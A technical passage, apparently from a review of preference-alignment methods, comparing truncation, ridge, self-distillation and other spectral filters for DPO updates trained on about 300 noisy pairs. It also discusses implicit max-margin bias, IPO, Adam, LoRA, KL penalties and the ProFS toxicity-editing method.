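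| Truncation with any monotone filter (Kim and colleagues) | New inputs | Any with bounded signal-to-noise ratio | Unspecified constant |

### What a constant factor leaves open at 300 pairs

With 300 pairs, a constant factor in the error can decide which method predicts best, even though it matters little to a theorist studying how error falls as $n$ grows. Variance is proportional to $1/n$, so a method with four times the variance of another is as noisy with 300 pairs as the other is with 75.

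The constant of Kim and colleagues may also be much larger than 4. They give no value for it and do not try to keep it small in their proof. For truncation, the bias bound includes the square of a quantity known only to be below 42. The separation at 300 pairs is also an unknown constant times $\sqrt{300}$ (about 17), so the theorem does not guarantee a 17-fold or even a twofold gain.

Ridge beats truncation on some problems. Green and Romanov (2024), in *The High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Principal Component Regression*, derive exact formulas for the error of truncation as the numbers of samples and features grow in proportion. When all features are independent and have equal variance, the best ridge penalty beats the best truncation at every signal-to-noise ratio and every ratio of features to samples. For example, with as many features as samples and a signal variance one quarter of the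 noise variance, the best truncation keeps no components, and the best ridge penalty has about 17% less error. Ridge's advantage here is compatible with a theorem in which truncation "dominates" ridge.

Kim and colleagues' theorem also assumes the best threshold for the problem, which someone with 300 pairs has to estimate. The proof constructs a suitable threshold from the inputs and the competing filter, but this helps only someone who already has a well-tuned competing filter and could use that instead.

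Of the remaining assumptions, a bounded signal-to-noise ratio is plausible for preference data, given how many labels are wrong. The proof also requires gradient features to have independent, light-tailed coordinates along their true eigenvectors, and it is much less clear that they do. The assumptions of a correct linear model and squared loss fit even less well, since DPO uses a logistic loss and its margins are only approximately linear in the weights. The theorem does not cover gradient descent with momentum, even in linear regression, because its filter is generally not monotone and can exceed 100%.

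### Signal in the weak directions

Green and Romanov recount a decades-long dispute among statisticians about whether it is safe to drop low-variance components. Mosteller and Tukey thought it generally was, because "nature can be tricky, but not downright mean." Jolliffe strongly disagreed and gave examples from real data in which low-variance components mattered for the response.

In a time-series example from Green and Romanov, each input is a stretch of a series in which every value is correlated with the one before, and the response always depends equally on all the values. If neighboring values are positively correlated, they tend to be high or low together, so their sum varies a lot and the signal lies in the strongest components. If they are negatively correlated, they tend to cancel, so their sum hardly varies and the signal lies in the weakest components. Tuned ridge did somewhat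 better than tuned truncation with negative correlation, and somewhat worse with strong positive correlation.

Preference data could have the same problem. Suppose the two responses in most pairs differ greatly in length but only slightly in accuracy, and the annotators judged accuracy. The length direction would dominate the gradient features, and the accuracy direction would be weak. An update truncated to the top few components would then fit whatever chance relation the labels have with length.

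Truncation can dominate every monotone filter and still predict badly, because the other monotone filters can fail too. A monotone filter can't keep more of a weak direction than of a strong one, so the theorem compares truncation only with methods that also favor strong directions, though less sharply. In the earlier example with a useful weak direction, truncation and ridge both had about eight times the error of least squares on the right four directions. The theorems guarantee that truncation's error is not much larger than ridge's in such cases, but not that either error is small.

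The theorems are no reason to believe that the signal lies in the top components. Truncation can predict much better than the other filters if the signal does lie there. Otherwise, finding the right directions by some other means matters more than the choice among monotone filters.

### When the sample components miss the true ones

Truncation can also fail when the signal lies entirely in the strongest true component, because it has to find that component from the sample. In the simplest model, one direction has variance $v$ and all the others have variance 1. Let $\gamma$ be the number of features divided by the number of samples. Green and Romanov use a known result on how well the leading sample component matches the true one. If $v\le1+\sqrt\gamma$, the two are uncorrelated in the limit. Above that point, the squared cosine of the angle between them is

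$$\frac{1-\gamma/(v-1)^2}{1+\gamma/(v-1)}$$

With 300 samples and 30,000 features, $\gamma$ is 100 and the critical variance is 11. The leading sample component would therefore carry no usable information about a direction with ten times the variance of any other. The squared cosine is 0.12 at $v=20$, about 0.5 at $v=101$, and only 0.91 at $v=1001$. A language model has far more than 30,000 weights, but its gradients don't spread their variance evenly over them, so the shape of the spectrum matters rather than the number of weights.

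The part of the signal that the leading sample component misses is spread thinly over the other sample components. Each of these is nearly uncorrelated with the true direction, but together they contain a good deal of it. The best number of components to keep may therefore be one, all of them, or something in between, even though only one true component matters.

For predictions on the training inputs, the best number of components to keep depends on the size of the signal relative to the noise. With 300 samples, 150 features and $v=3$, keeping only the leading component is best if the signal is below about 0.6 times the noise variance, and keeping all 150 is best if it is above about 85 times. Between those values, it is best to keep an intermediate number. Green and Romanov therefore caution against the common practice of keeping only components that stand out in a plot of the eigenvalues.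 That practice is more defensible for noisy preference labels than their general warning might suggest, because a low signal-to-noise ratio favors keeping few components.

Truncation is well suited to a model in which a small number of hidden factors drives both the inputs and the response, and each feature is a noisy mixture of those factors. As the number of features grows, the leading sample components align with the factors, and the best number of components to keep equals the number of factors. With enough features, truncation has strictly lower error than ridge regression with the best penalty. That penalty is close to zero because the noise in so many features already regularizes the fit, but removing the surplus components still reduces the error.

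The same pattern appears in a model closer to a neural network. Its features are the outputs of a layer with random weights and a nonlinear activation, and a linear fit to these features predicts the response. Green and Romanov simulated this model with 300 samples and 100 hidden variables. When the layer was wide enough, truncating to about 100 components predicted better than fitting the data exactly, but adding a ridge penalty did not. They suggest that truncation might help in fitting two-layer networks even where ridge does not. Their formulas closely match the simulations but have not been proved for the nonlinear model.

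This is probably the best theoretical case for truncation in preference alignment. It requires that a few factors account for most of the systematic differences between responses, that the preference depends on those factors, and that very many weights each reflect them weakly.

### Filters that keep more than the least-squares fit

The error in the case with $v=101$ can be corrected, but not by any monotone shrinkage filter. Half of the squared length of the leading sample component lies in weak features that happen to line up with the strong direction in these 300 samples. The component fits the signal fully on the training inputs, but on a new input the chance alignment is gone and only about half of the right prediction remains. Adding or removing components doesn't correct this shortfall.

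Zhao (2026), in *De-floored Principal Component Regression*, traces the loss to the eigenvalues. The 30,000 weak features together add roughly the same amount, a floor, to every sample eigenvalue. The floor is the total variance of the weak features divided by the number of samples, which is 100 here. A strong direction with eigenvalue $s$ therefore appears in the sample with an eigenvalue of about $s+a$, where $a$ is the floor. Truncation divides by that inflated value and recovers only a fraction

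$$\frac{s}{s+a}$$

of the true coefficient. De-floored regression keeps the same components but subtracts the floor before dividing. The average of the discarded eigenvalues serves as an estimate of the floor, so no further data is necessary. As a spectral filter, it keeps a fraction $z/(z-a)$ of each retained component, which is more than 100% and in this example about 200%.

The correction can reduce the error substantially. Suppose the strong direction carries a signal of 0.1 and $\sigma^2=1$, as in the earlier examples. Ordinary truncation to one component loses 26% of the signal on new inputs, and its error is about 0.027. The correction reduces the loss to about 1%. It doubles the noise along with the signal, which quadruples the variance, but the variance was so small that the total error still falls to about 0.004.

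Zhao proves that, under certain conditions, the error of de-floored regression becomes negligible relative to that of ordinary truncation at any rank. There must be many weak directions relative to the number of samples, and none of them may have a large eigenvalue, so that the floor is nearly equal in all directions. The floor must be comparable to the strong eigenvalues. Almost all of the signal must lie in the strong directions, and the signal must be large compared with the noise in estimating those directions.

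If the weak features are only a few times more numerous than the samples, the discarded eigenvalues spread out and their average is not the best amount to subtract. With twice as many weak features as samples, and a strong direction with four times their variance, the best correction is 2.67 times the weak variance, while the average floor is 2 times. Subtraction is also risky when a retained eigenvalue is close to the floor, because the fit then divides by a number near zero. Zhao's simulations apply a correction only if it leaves at least a tenth of the smallest retained eigenvalue.

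One could check preference data for a floor by computing the 300 × 300 matrix of inner products between the gradient features of 300 pairs. A long, nearly flat run of eigenvalues would suggest a floor. However, the correction may matter less for ranking responses than for squared error, because doubling all the predicted margins does not change which response the model favors.

A more general way out of the monotone class is self-distillation, which trains a model partly on its own predictions. Lecoiu, Mukherjee and Sur (2026), in *Self-Distillation is Optimal Among Spectral Shrinkage Estimators*, study it in linear regression. One fits a ridge regression with penalty $\lambda_0$, then fits another with penalty $\lambda_1$ that gives weight $\xi$ to the first model's predictions and $1-\xi$ to the original targets. The result is a spectral filter:

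$$g(z)=\frac{z}{z+\lambda_1}\left[(1-\xi)+\xi\,\frac{z}{z+\lambda_0}\right]$$

Each further step adds another penalty and another weight, which makes the filter more flexible.

The main theorem concerns inputs with $s$ unusually strong directions, each of a different strength, and equal variance in all other directions. In the limit of many samples and features, $s$ steps of self-distillation attain the lowest error of any continuous spectral filter, and fewer steps do not. This error is strictly lower than that of ridge, truncation or gradient descent with any finite number of steps. If there are no strong directions, plain ridge is already optimal.

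This result is compatible with that of Kim and colleagues. Lecoiu and colleagues prove that the error is lower but give no general bound on how much lower, and dominance in Kim and colleagues' sense allows for differences within a constant factor. The optimal filter of Lecoiu and colleagues can also lie outside the monotone shrinkage class, because all but one of its $s+1$ ridge penalties are negative. A negative penalty makes the divisor smaller, much as subtracting a floor does. The more familiar kind of self-distillation, with positive penalties and weights between 0 and 1, always gives a monotone shrinkage filter, so by Kim and colleagues' theorem it can't beat well-tuned truncation by more than a constant factor.

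The optimal version also has more settings. For three strong directions, it needs four penalties and three weights, while truncation needs one threshold. Lecoiu and colleagues provide a form of cross-validation that selects all of these settings from the training data, and prove that it works in the limit of large samples. With 300 noisy pairs, errors in choosing seven settings could easily outweigh the gain from the better filter.

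## Where a preference update departs from linear regression

The results on spectral filters assume that predictions are linear in the coefficients and that training minimizes squared error. DPO meets the first condition only while the update is small, and the second only near the start of training. The difference in loss matters a lot with 300 pairs, because a large model can fit every label and DPO then has no finite optimum.

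### DPO as logistic regression

For a small update, the margin of pair $i$ is approximately $\langle\phi_i,\Delta\theta\rangle$, where the gradient feature is

$$\phi_i=\beta\left[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i^+\mid x_i)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i^-\mid x_i)\right]$$

at the starting weights. There is no constant term because every margin starts at zero. Substituting this into the DPO loss gives

$$L(\Delta\theta)=\frac1n\sum_i\log\left(1+e^{-\langle\phi_i,\Delta\theta\rangle}\right)$$

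This is logistic regression on the gradient features, without an intercept. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that a large enough $\beta$ makes the approximation as accurate as desired, because the model then moves less.

The label enters only through the sign of $\phi_i$, since swapping the two responses turns $\phi_i$ into $-\phi_i$. The feature covariance is an average of products $\phi_i\phi_i^\top$, which stay the same when the sign flips, so the principal directions and their eigenvalues do not depend on the labels. PCR therefore ranks the directions by strength in the same order whether the labels are right or wrong, and even correct labels don't help it find the useful ones.

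### The first steps

Before training, $\sigma(-m_i)$ is one half for every pair, so the first gradient step is

$$\Delta\theta=\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac1n\sum_i\phi_i$$

This is half the learning rate times the average gradient feature, with every pair weighted equally. If each label is wrong with probability $\epsilon$, the expected average is multiplied by $1-2\epsilon$ but keeps its direction. With 20% of labels wrong, it is 60% as large as it would be with correct labels.

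At this stage the logistic loss is almost a squared loss. Expanding it around zero gives

$$\log(1+e^{-m})\approx\log 2-\frac m2+\frac{m^2}8=\frac{(m-2)^2}8+\text{constant}$$

DPO thus starts out as approximately least squares with a target margin of 2 for every pair. The gradient-flow filter applies with time slowed by a factor of four, which gives $1-e^{-\tau\lambda_i/4}$. The squared loss gives a pair a gradient weight of 0.25 at a margin of 1, where the true weight is 0.27, and a weight of zero at a margin of 2, where the true weight is 0.12. The filters are a good approximation until the margins reach about 1, which at $\beta=0.1$ is a shift of 10 in the log-probability gap.

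After that, the curvature of the loss changes. It is an average of $\phi_i\phi_i^\top$ with weights $\sigma(m_i)\sigma(-m_i)$, which start at 0.25 and fall to 0.045 at a margin of 3. Because the weights fall at different rates for different pairs, the directions along which training separates into one-dimensional problems keep changing. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) gives this changing curvature as a reason the exact calculations for least squares do not carry over to logistic regression.

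### Full training and the maximum margin

Because there are far more weights than pairs, the 300 gradient features are normally linearly independent. The equations $\langle\phi_i,\Delta\theta\rangle=1$ then have a solution, so some update ranks every pair as labelled, however many labels are wrong. Doubling that update doubles every margin and lowers the loss, so no finite update minimizes the loss. Least squares would stop at the smallest update that hits the targets.

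Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where gradient descent goes in this situation. After $t$ steps,

$$\Delta\theta(t)=\hat w\log t+\rho(t)$$

where $\hat w$ is the shortest vector that gives every pair a margin of at least 1, and $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets. The update grows forever while turning towards $\hat w$, the maximum-margin direction. This happens because a well-ranked pair's weight in the gradient is about $e^{-m}$. A pair with a margin of 5 has about 20 times the weight of a pair with a margin of 8, so the pairs with the smallest margins, the support pairs, eventually determine the direction.

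The direction turns very slowly. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, the loss falls about a thousandfold, but the error in the direction only halves. "Until the training loss is low" is therefore an imprecise description of full gradient training, because two runs that both reach a low loss can end at quite different updates.

Wu and colleagues compare stopping training early with continuing to the limit, when inputs are Gaussian and labels follow a logistic model. With the best stopping time, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the sample grows. In the limit of long training, the logistic loss on new data is infinite, partly because a single wrong ranking with an enormous margin adds an enormous loss. They also find that, on a class of problems with few useful directions and somewhat more dimensions than samples, any update that fits all the training labels ranks pairs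 with an excess error of at least order $1/\sqrt{\log n}$. Increasing $n$ from 300 pairs to 90,000 would reduce this bound by a factor of only 1.4. Their stopping time depends on the true coefficients, so nobody could compute it in practice.

Early stopping still resembles a ridge penalty under the logistic loss, but less closely than in linear regression. Wu and colleagues prove that, with $\lambda=1/(\eta t)$, the angle between the two updates is at most 45 degrees and one is between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long as the other. In linear regression, gradient flow keeps between 1 and 1.3 times as much of the update in every direction as ridge does.

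### What fitting wrong labels costs

An example with an exact solution shows how much damage full training can do. Suppose each of 300 pairs has a gradient feature with two components of size 1, one along a shared direction that represents the preference and one along a private direction that no other pair has. Sixty of the pairs are mislabeled, so their shared components point the wrong way.

| | First step | Maximum margin |
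|---|---|---|
| Weight of a mislabelled pair relative to a correct one | 1 | 4.0 |
| Share of total weight on the 60 mislabelled pairs | 20% | 50% |
| Shared part of the update relative to its private part | 10.4 | 0.043 |

If all labels were correct, the last row would be 17.3 in both columns, so full training would be harmless. With 20% of labels wrong, full training makes the update 240 times worse by this measure, because overriding the shared direction for 60 pairs requires large changes along their private directions.

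The shared part still has the right sign, so the model correctly ranks a new pair that shares nothing else with the 300 pairs. But it misranks a new pair whose feature has a component of only 0.05 against the private part. Overlaps of that size seem likely, because real responses share vocabulary, format and topic with many others.

All 300 pairs in this example are support pairs, which Wu and colleagues note is common in high dimensions. When every pair is a support pair, the maximum-margin direction equals the direction of the least-squares fit with equal targets. The damage then comes from fitting every label, and a squared loss would cause it too.

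### How training weight concentrates on a few pairs

Sasaki and Sato apply the maximum-margin result to linearized DPO. Under gradient flow up to time $T$, the update is exactly

$$\Delta\theta(T)=\sum_iA_i(T)\,\phi_i,\qquad A_i(T)=\int_0^T\sigma(-m_i)\,dt$$

so $A_i$ is the total weight that pair $i$ has had during training. Their theorem describes the limiting direction as a sparse combination of sparse vectors: only the support pairs contribute, and each pair's gradient feature has few nonzero entries. It assumes that the pairs are separable and that the features are sparse.

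They then measured $A_i$ in real networks trained on 1,000 pairs. The table gives the share of total $A_i$ that comes from the top 10% of pairs. This share would be 10% if all pairs had equal weight.

| Model | After 1 epoch | Later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (124 million weights) | 10.9% | 39.6% after 1,000 epochs |
| GPT-2 Medium (355 million) | 11.0% | 43.7% after 1,000 epochs |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 11.8% | 52.5% after 3 epochs |
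| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 11.2% | 43.8% after 3 epochs |

The GPT-2 models were trained on HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons from Anthropic, and the larger models on UltraFeedback, which has labels from GPT-4. The concentration appeared in the larger models after only three epochs, an ordinary length for a preference run, so it does not require extreme training. It is only partial, since the other 90% of pairs still hold about half the weight or more.

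Sasaki and Sato also report that at most 14 of 100 pairs can be support pairs for GPT-2 Small, and at most 11 for GPT-2 Medium. These figures can't be right, because the bound they come from, $\lambda_{\max}/\gamma^2$, is never below the total number of pairs, $n$. Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products between features, and $\gamma$ is the smallest margin of the best unit-length update. The smallest margin is at most the average margin, which is at most the length of the average feature, $\|\bar\phi\|$, while the eigenvalue is at least $n\|\bar\phi\|^2$. The reported values may combine features and margins on different scales. The measured concentration is then the only evidence that there are few support pairs.

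The evidence for sparse features is more direct. In five models from 124 million to 9 billion weights, more than 90% of the entries of a representative DPO gradient feature were near zero, compared with 4% to 20% for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Sasaki and Sato attribute this to tokens the two responses share, whose gradients cancel. But sparse features don't guarantee a sparse update. The feature for Llama-3-8B has about 7.5% of its entries away from zero, so 14 pairs with different nonzero entries could together change every weight. Sparsity also doesn't imply low rank, since a diagonal matrix is mostly zeros and can still have full rank.

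A pair accumulates weight by staying badly ranked. Some of these pairs are mislabelled, while others are correctly labelled but hard, and carry useful information. Sasaki and Sato do not separate the two. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites an estimate that 25% to 30% of HH-RLHF labels are wrong, which would be enough to fill the top tenth more than twice over.

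Im and Li analyze short training, which ends while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. In their model, preferred and rejected examples form two clusters on a sphere. The ranking error stays near zero as long as the share of wrong labels is below one half by a gap of order $\sqrt{\log n/n}$, or by a wider gap if the clusters are diffuse. They also fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B for two epochs on statements about AI behavior, with up to half the labels flipped. Accuracy held until a higher noise rate for the behavior whose two kinds of statements were farther apart in the model's representation. So short training can tolerate many wrong labels if the pairs agree on a strong direction, which fits the first step, where random flips mostly cancel.

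### IPO keeps the squared loss

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) traces DPO's unbounded margins to preferences that look certain in the data. Suppose 80% of annotators would prefer one response, but the dataset contains only one vote, which favours it. The observed preference rate is then 100%, and only an infinite margin matches that rate. The optimal model gives the rejected response zero probability whatever the value of $\beta$, so the regularisation meant to keep it close to the reference model has no effect.

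Their alternative, IPO, replaces the logistic loss with

$$\left(h_i-\frac1{2\tau}\right)^2$$

where $h_i=m_i/\beta$ is the shift in the log-probability gap and $\tau$ sets the strength of regularization. In the linear approximation this is ordinary least squares, and the filter formulas apply for the whole of training. The match with early DPO is $\tau=\beta/4$. At $\beta=0.1$ both methods initially aim to shift the gap by 20.

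Least squares also lets us measure the noise in preference labels in the units of the earlier examples. If the order of the two responses is fixed, the target is $+1$ or $-1$ (in units of $1/2\tau$), depending on the vote. When 80% of votes favor one response, the target has mean 0.6 and variance 0.64. The signal is the squared mean, $0.6^2=0.36$, which is about 0.56 times the noise variance. With 70% agreement, the ratio is about 0.19. The ratio of 0.3 in the earlier examples is therefore in a realistic range.

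IPO does not protect against wrong labels. A pair's weight in the IPO gradient is proportional to the distance between its margin and the target, so it grows without limit for a badly ranked pair, whereas its weight in DPO never exceeds 1. With the two losses matched at the start, a mislabelled pair at a margin of −6 has twice as much weight under IPO as under DPO. If IPO trains to convergence, it fits every wrong label exactly. In the 300-pair example it finishes in the same direction as DPO, although IPO has the advantage that its update stays finite.

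A finite target can also be too small. In the earlier example, the reference model gave the preferred response a log-probability 10 lower than the rejected one. IPO with $\tau=0.1$ has a target shift of 5, which leaves the model assigning a higher probability to the rejected response. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) makes the general point that the target has to exceed the reference model's bias. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) observes that IPO limits the change in the ratio of the two probabilities but not the change in each. Both responses can therefore become much less likely.

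### Adam takes a different path

The maximum-margin result is for gradient descent, but most language-model training uses Adam. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its size, so all weights move by similar amounts. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that, on separable data, Adam turns towards a different maximum-margin solution, which limits the largest change to any single weight instead of the sum of squared changes.

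Adam also adds a small constant to the divisor, $10^{-8}$ by default in PyTorch. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) shows that this constant eventually makes Adam behave like gradient descent. If the learning rate decays as one over the square root of the step number, the number of steps needed to get close to the usual maximum-margin solution grows as a power of the constant's inverse, which is $10^8$ by default. A preference run on 300 pairs is unlikely to get there. These results are for steps that use all the data. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) finds that with one example per step, the limit depends on the dataset and is the same as for gradient descent on some datasets.

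Adam's steps, unlike those of gradient descent, are not weighted sums of gradient features, so they can move the weights in directions that none of the 300 pairs test. Adam also enlarges small gradient entries relative to large ones, which weakens the case for a sparse update.

### Three meanings of truncation

Truncating a preference update can mean using PCR on the gradient features, limiting the rank of each matrix's update, or removing a subspace of hidden activations. The regression theorems cover only the PCR version.

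| Operation | What decides the directions | Numbers left to fit at the smallest setting |
|---|---|---|
| PCR on gradient features | Variance of the features across pairs | 1 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | Training | About 1.8 million |
| Removing an activation subspace | Variance of activation differences | None |

Applying PCR would mean computing the inner products between all 300 gradient features, taking the leading eigenvectors of that 300 × 300 matrix, and restricting the update to the corresponding combinations of features. Keeping three directions leaves three numbers to fit. For a model with seven billion weights, storing the features would take about 4.2 terabytes at two bytes per number, although computing the inner products doesn't require all of them at once. A single direction usually changes every weight matrix, often by a matrix of high rank, because the gradient of a response's log-probability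 sums one rank-one term per token.

LoRA limits the rank of each matrix's update, which is a much weaker restriction. Take a model with seven matrices of 4096 × 4096 in each of 32 layers. That makes 224 matrices, which together hold about 3.8 billion weights. At rank 1, each matrix has a column and a row of 4,096 trainable numbers:

$$224\times(4096+4096)=1{,}835{,}008$$

That is over 6,000 numbers per pair at the smallest possible rank. In the linear approximation, 300 margins can fix at most 300 combinations of those numbers.

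LoRA's low rank does not remove weak directions as PCR does, and the start of training shows why. $B$ is zero at first, so small changes to $A$ have no effect and only the 917,504 numbers in $B$ matter. These are still enough to fit any 300 labels, barring coincidences. $A$ is random, and averaged over its values, the inner products between the pairs' features are proportional to those in full fine-tuning. LoRA therefore starts with roughly the same strong and weak directions among the pairs as full fine-tuning, and drops none of them. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier work bounded the difference between the two sets of inner products.

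An update with few trainable parameters need not be low-rank. *Orthogonal Finetuning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) only rotates and rescales the existing weight matrices, which preserves the angles between the weight vectors of different neurons. A rotation can change a matrix in every direction, yet the method trains 0.0086% as many parameters as the model has weights. For a 7-billion-weight model, that is about 600,000 parameters, or 2,000 per preference pair with 300 pairs.

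Uppaal and colleagues remove an activation subspace from the weights without using gradients or margins. If the columns of $U$ are the $k$ directions to remove, the edit replaces $W$ with $(I-UU^\top)W$. The update, $-UU^\top W$, has rank at most $k$ and requires no training once $U$ is fixed. The method resembles PCR because variance across the pairs selects the directions. But this is the variance of activations, and activations can differ strongly along a direction in which changing the weights has little effect on the margins.

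PCR's directions are uncorrelated in the sample, so in least squares, dropping one leaves the fit along the others unchanged. Restricting the update to some other subspace can distort the fit that remains. Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three responses whose rewards are 2, 3 and 1, and a model with one adjustable number. Raising that number makes the first response more likely and the second less likely. If the dataset mostly compares the first response with the third, DPO raises the number, because the first response usually wins. The model then favors the first response over the second, even though the second has the highest reward, and its average reward falls. With 80% of comparisons between the first and third responses and 10% for each of the other two pairs, even the first gradient step moves the number in the wrong direction. More data would not help, since the votes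 in this example already follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true rewards.

### A KL penalty is a weighted ridge penalty

The objective behind DPO penalizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model, and it is tempting to think of this as a ridge penalty. For a small update,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\approx\frac12\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta,\qquad F=\mathbb E\left[ss^\top\right],\quad s=\nabla\log\pi_{\theta}(y\mid x)$$

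with the gradients at the starting weights and the responses $y$ drawn from the reference model. The first-order term vanishes because probabilities always add up to one. The matrix $F$ is the Fisher information matrix. Plain ridge would have a multiple of the identity in its place.

The difference matters most in weak directions, where a step hardly changes the model's output probabilities. The ridge penalty depends only on the step's length, while the KL penalty is close to zero for a step in these directions. Gopalan and colleagues show that for large $\beta$, maximizing reward under the KL penalty amounts to a natural-gradient step, $\Delta\theta=F^{-1}g/\beta$, where $g$ is the gradient of the expected reward. Multiplying by $F^{-1}$ enlarges the step along weak directions.

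If both responses in every pair are independent samples from the reference model, the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ over all possible pairs is $2\beta^2F$. This is because $s$ averages zero for each prompt, so the difference between two independent values of $s$ has twice the covariance of one. The KL penalty therefore weights each direction in proportion to its feature variance. Ridge is useful because it shrinks strong directions less than weak ones, and this weighting removes that difference.

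The two-pair example shows the effect if $F$ is proportional to the sample covariance, whose eigenvalues were 8 and 0.02. The best update was (0.5, 0.5) and the noisy least-squares fit was (1.5, −0.5). Ridge with a penalty of 1 keeps 89% of the fit along the strong direction and 2% along the weak one, giving (0.46, 0.42). A KL penalty that keeps 89% along the strong direction also keeps 89% along the weak one, giving (1.33, −0.44), which is smaller than the least-squares fit but just as wrong in direction.

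With 300 pairs the match is less exact, because $F$ averages over all prompts while the sample covers only 300. A KL penalty can therefore protect the model's general behavior by limiting changes that would show up on other prompts, but it doesn't replace truncation or ridge for handling noisy labels.

### When the gradient features change

Everything so far treats the gradient features as fixed, but they depend on the weights and change during training. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) works through a small example, a network of three linear layers. When one step updates two layers, the output changes by a first-order amount plus an extra term from the interaction between the two updates. The first-order amount is proportional to the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, and the extra term is proportional to the square of that derivative. The derivative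 is large in pretraining, so the extra term matters. In fine-tuning with a suitable prompt, the model can nearly do the task already, so the derivative is small and the linear approximation holds.

DPO doesn't fit neatly into either case. Every pair starts at a margin of zero, where the derivative with respect to the log-probability gap is half of $\beta$, or 0.05 at the usual setting. Each step is probably close to linear, but over a long run the steps can add up to a very large movement. In one run by Sasaki and Sato, GPT-2 Medium trained on 100 pairs had an average log-probability gap of 11.7 after one epoch, 54.0 after 100 and 128.6 after 1,000. The features at the starting weights are unlikely to still describe the model by then.

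*Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Erdogan, 2026) compares ordinary DPO with DPO on a linearized version of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Each method learned one update for helpfulness and another for verbosity, from 6,000 pairs each, and Erdogan then added the two in different proportions. The linearized version gave more helpful answers at similar verbosity for almost all mixtures. When Erdogan scaled the verbosity update up to five times its trained size, some of the ordinary DPO models abruptly lost helpfulness, while the linearized ones changed smoothly. The ordinary model was therefore not linear at several times the trained update, but this result doesn't show how linear it was at the trained size.

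The same comparison suggests that giving up feature change can have little downside, at least for a small model and one pass through the data. Linearized training took about 3.5 hours per objective, compared with 2.5 for ordinary DPO. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* gets a similar effect with less computation by adding a penalty that keeps the weights close to their starting values. This is a plain ridge penalty on the update, so it both shrinks weak directions and helps keep the linear theory valid.

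## Removing a subspace found from preference pairs

ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces), the editing method of Uppaal and colleagues, is the clearest case of hard truncation in preference alignment. It finds a few directions in a model's activations and deletes them from the weights, without any training. With 50 pairs it made GPT-2 much less toxic, while DPO on 50 pairs changed almost nothing. This is weaker evidence for truncation than it seems, because ProFS also moves the weights further than a short DPO run does, and its directions hardly depend on which text in each pair is labeled as preferred.

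### From text pairs to edited weights

Each pair consists of a toxic text and a non-toxic one. At a given layer, ProFS takes the model's hidden representation of each text, which in GPT-2 medium is a vector of 1,024 numbers, and subtracts the non-toxic vector from the toxic one. Doing this for 500 pairs produces a table of 500 differences.

ProFS then averages the non-toxic vectors to get a mean $\mu$, and removes the component along $\mu$ from every difference. One can interpret $\mu$ by comparing it with the model's output vector for each token in its vocabulary. The closest tokens are "the", "and" and punctuation marks, so the model needs this direction for ordinary writing.

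The method then takes an SVD of the table and uses the top $k$ directions as the columns of a matrix $U$. In layer 14 of GPT-2 medium, the first two directions match swear words, and the next two match news and political terms. Uppaal and colleagues narrowed the range of $k$ with a rank-selection method called ScreeNot, then kept two directions for GPT-2 and ten for models with 6 to 7 billion weights.

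The edit then replaces $W$ with $(I-UU^\top)W$, where $W$ is the second matrix of a layer's MLP block, the part of the layer that processes each token separately. The output of this matrix is added to the hidden representation, and after the edit it has no component along the deleted directions. In GPT-2 medium, the edit covers layers 15 to 24, the top of the network. It does not remove what the attention blocks or the lower layers add along those directions.

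Skipping the removal of $\mu$ raises perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 32.5 to 94.9. Measured toxicity falls from 26.8% to 9.9% because the output is largely nonsense, which is rarely toxic. A toxicity score therefore means little without a measure of fluency.

### The factor model and the first DPO step

The justification for the SVD is a factor model, in which each hidden vector is a sum of a few parts:

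$$h_i^{\text{toxic}}=a_i\mu+Qf_i+Rc_i+e_i,\qquad h_i^{\text{clean}}=a_i'\mu+Rc_i+e_i'$$

The columns of $Q$ are the toxic directions, and $f_i$ gives the strength of each one in text $i$. The term $Rc_i$ is the context that both texts share, such as the topic, and $e_i$ and $e_i'$ are noise. Subtraction cancels the context and the projection removes $\mu$, so only the toxic part and some noise remain. The top SVD directions then approximate the span of $Q$.

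Context cancels only if both texts in a pair share it. In the data of Uppaal and colleagues, the two texts often share little more than their opening words. In one pair, the non-toxic text goes on to describe interviews with artists and musicians, while the toxic text is about a garbage dump. The political terms in the third and fourth directions are presumably context that failed to cancel, and removing ten directions from the larger models risks deleting more of it.

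Uppaal and colleagues argue that ProFS is a denoised version of a single DPO step. They use a simple model in which the score of the next token is $q^\top Wh$, where $q$ is that token's output vector. The first DPO gradient is then, up to sign and scale,

$$\frac1n\sum_i\left[q_i^{\text{toxic}}(h_i^{\text{toxic}})^\top-q_i^{\text{clean}}(h_i^{\text{clean}})^\top\right]$$

Substituting the factor model shows that this average contains $\mu$, noise and context as well as the toxic directions. The context remains because the two texts continue with different tokens, which multiply it by different vectors. DPO moves the weights along the whole mixture, whereas ProFS extracts only the top directions. In GPT-2, the subspace ProFS deletes accounted for much more of DPO's first gradient than of a random matrix. Its share rose as the number of pairs went from 8 to 128, as expected if averaging removes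 noise.

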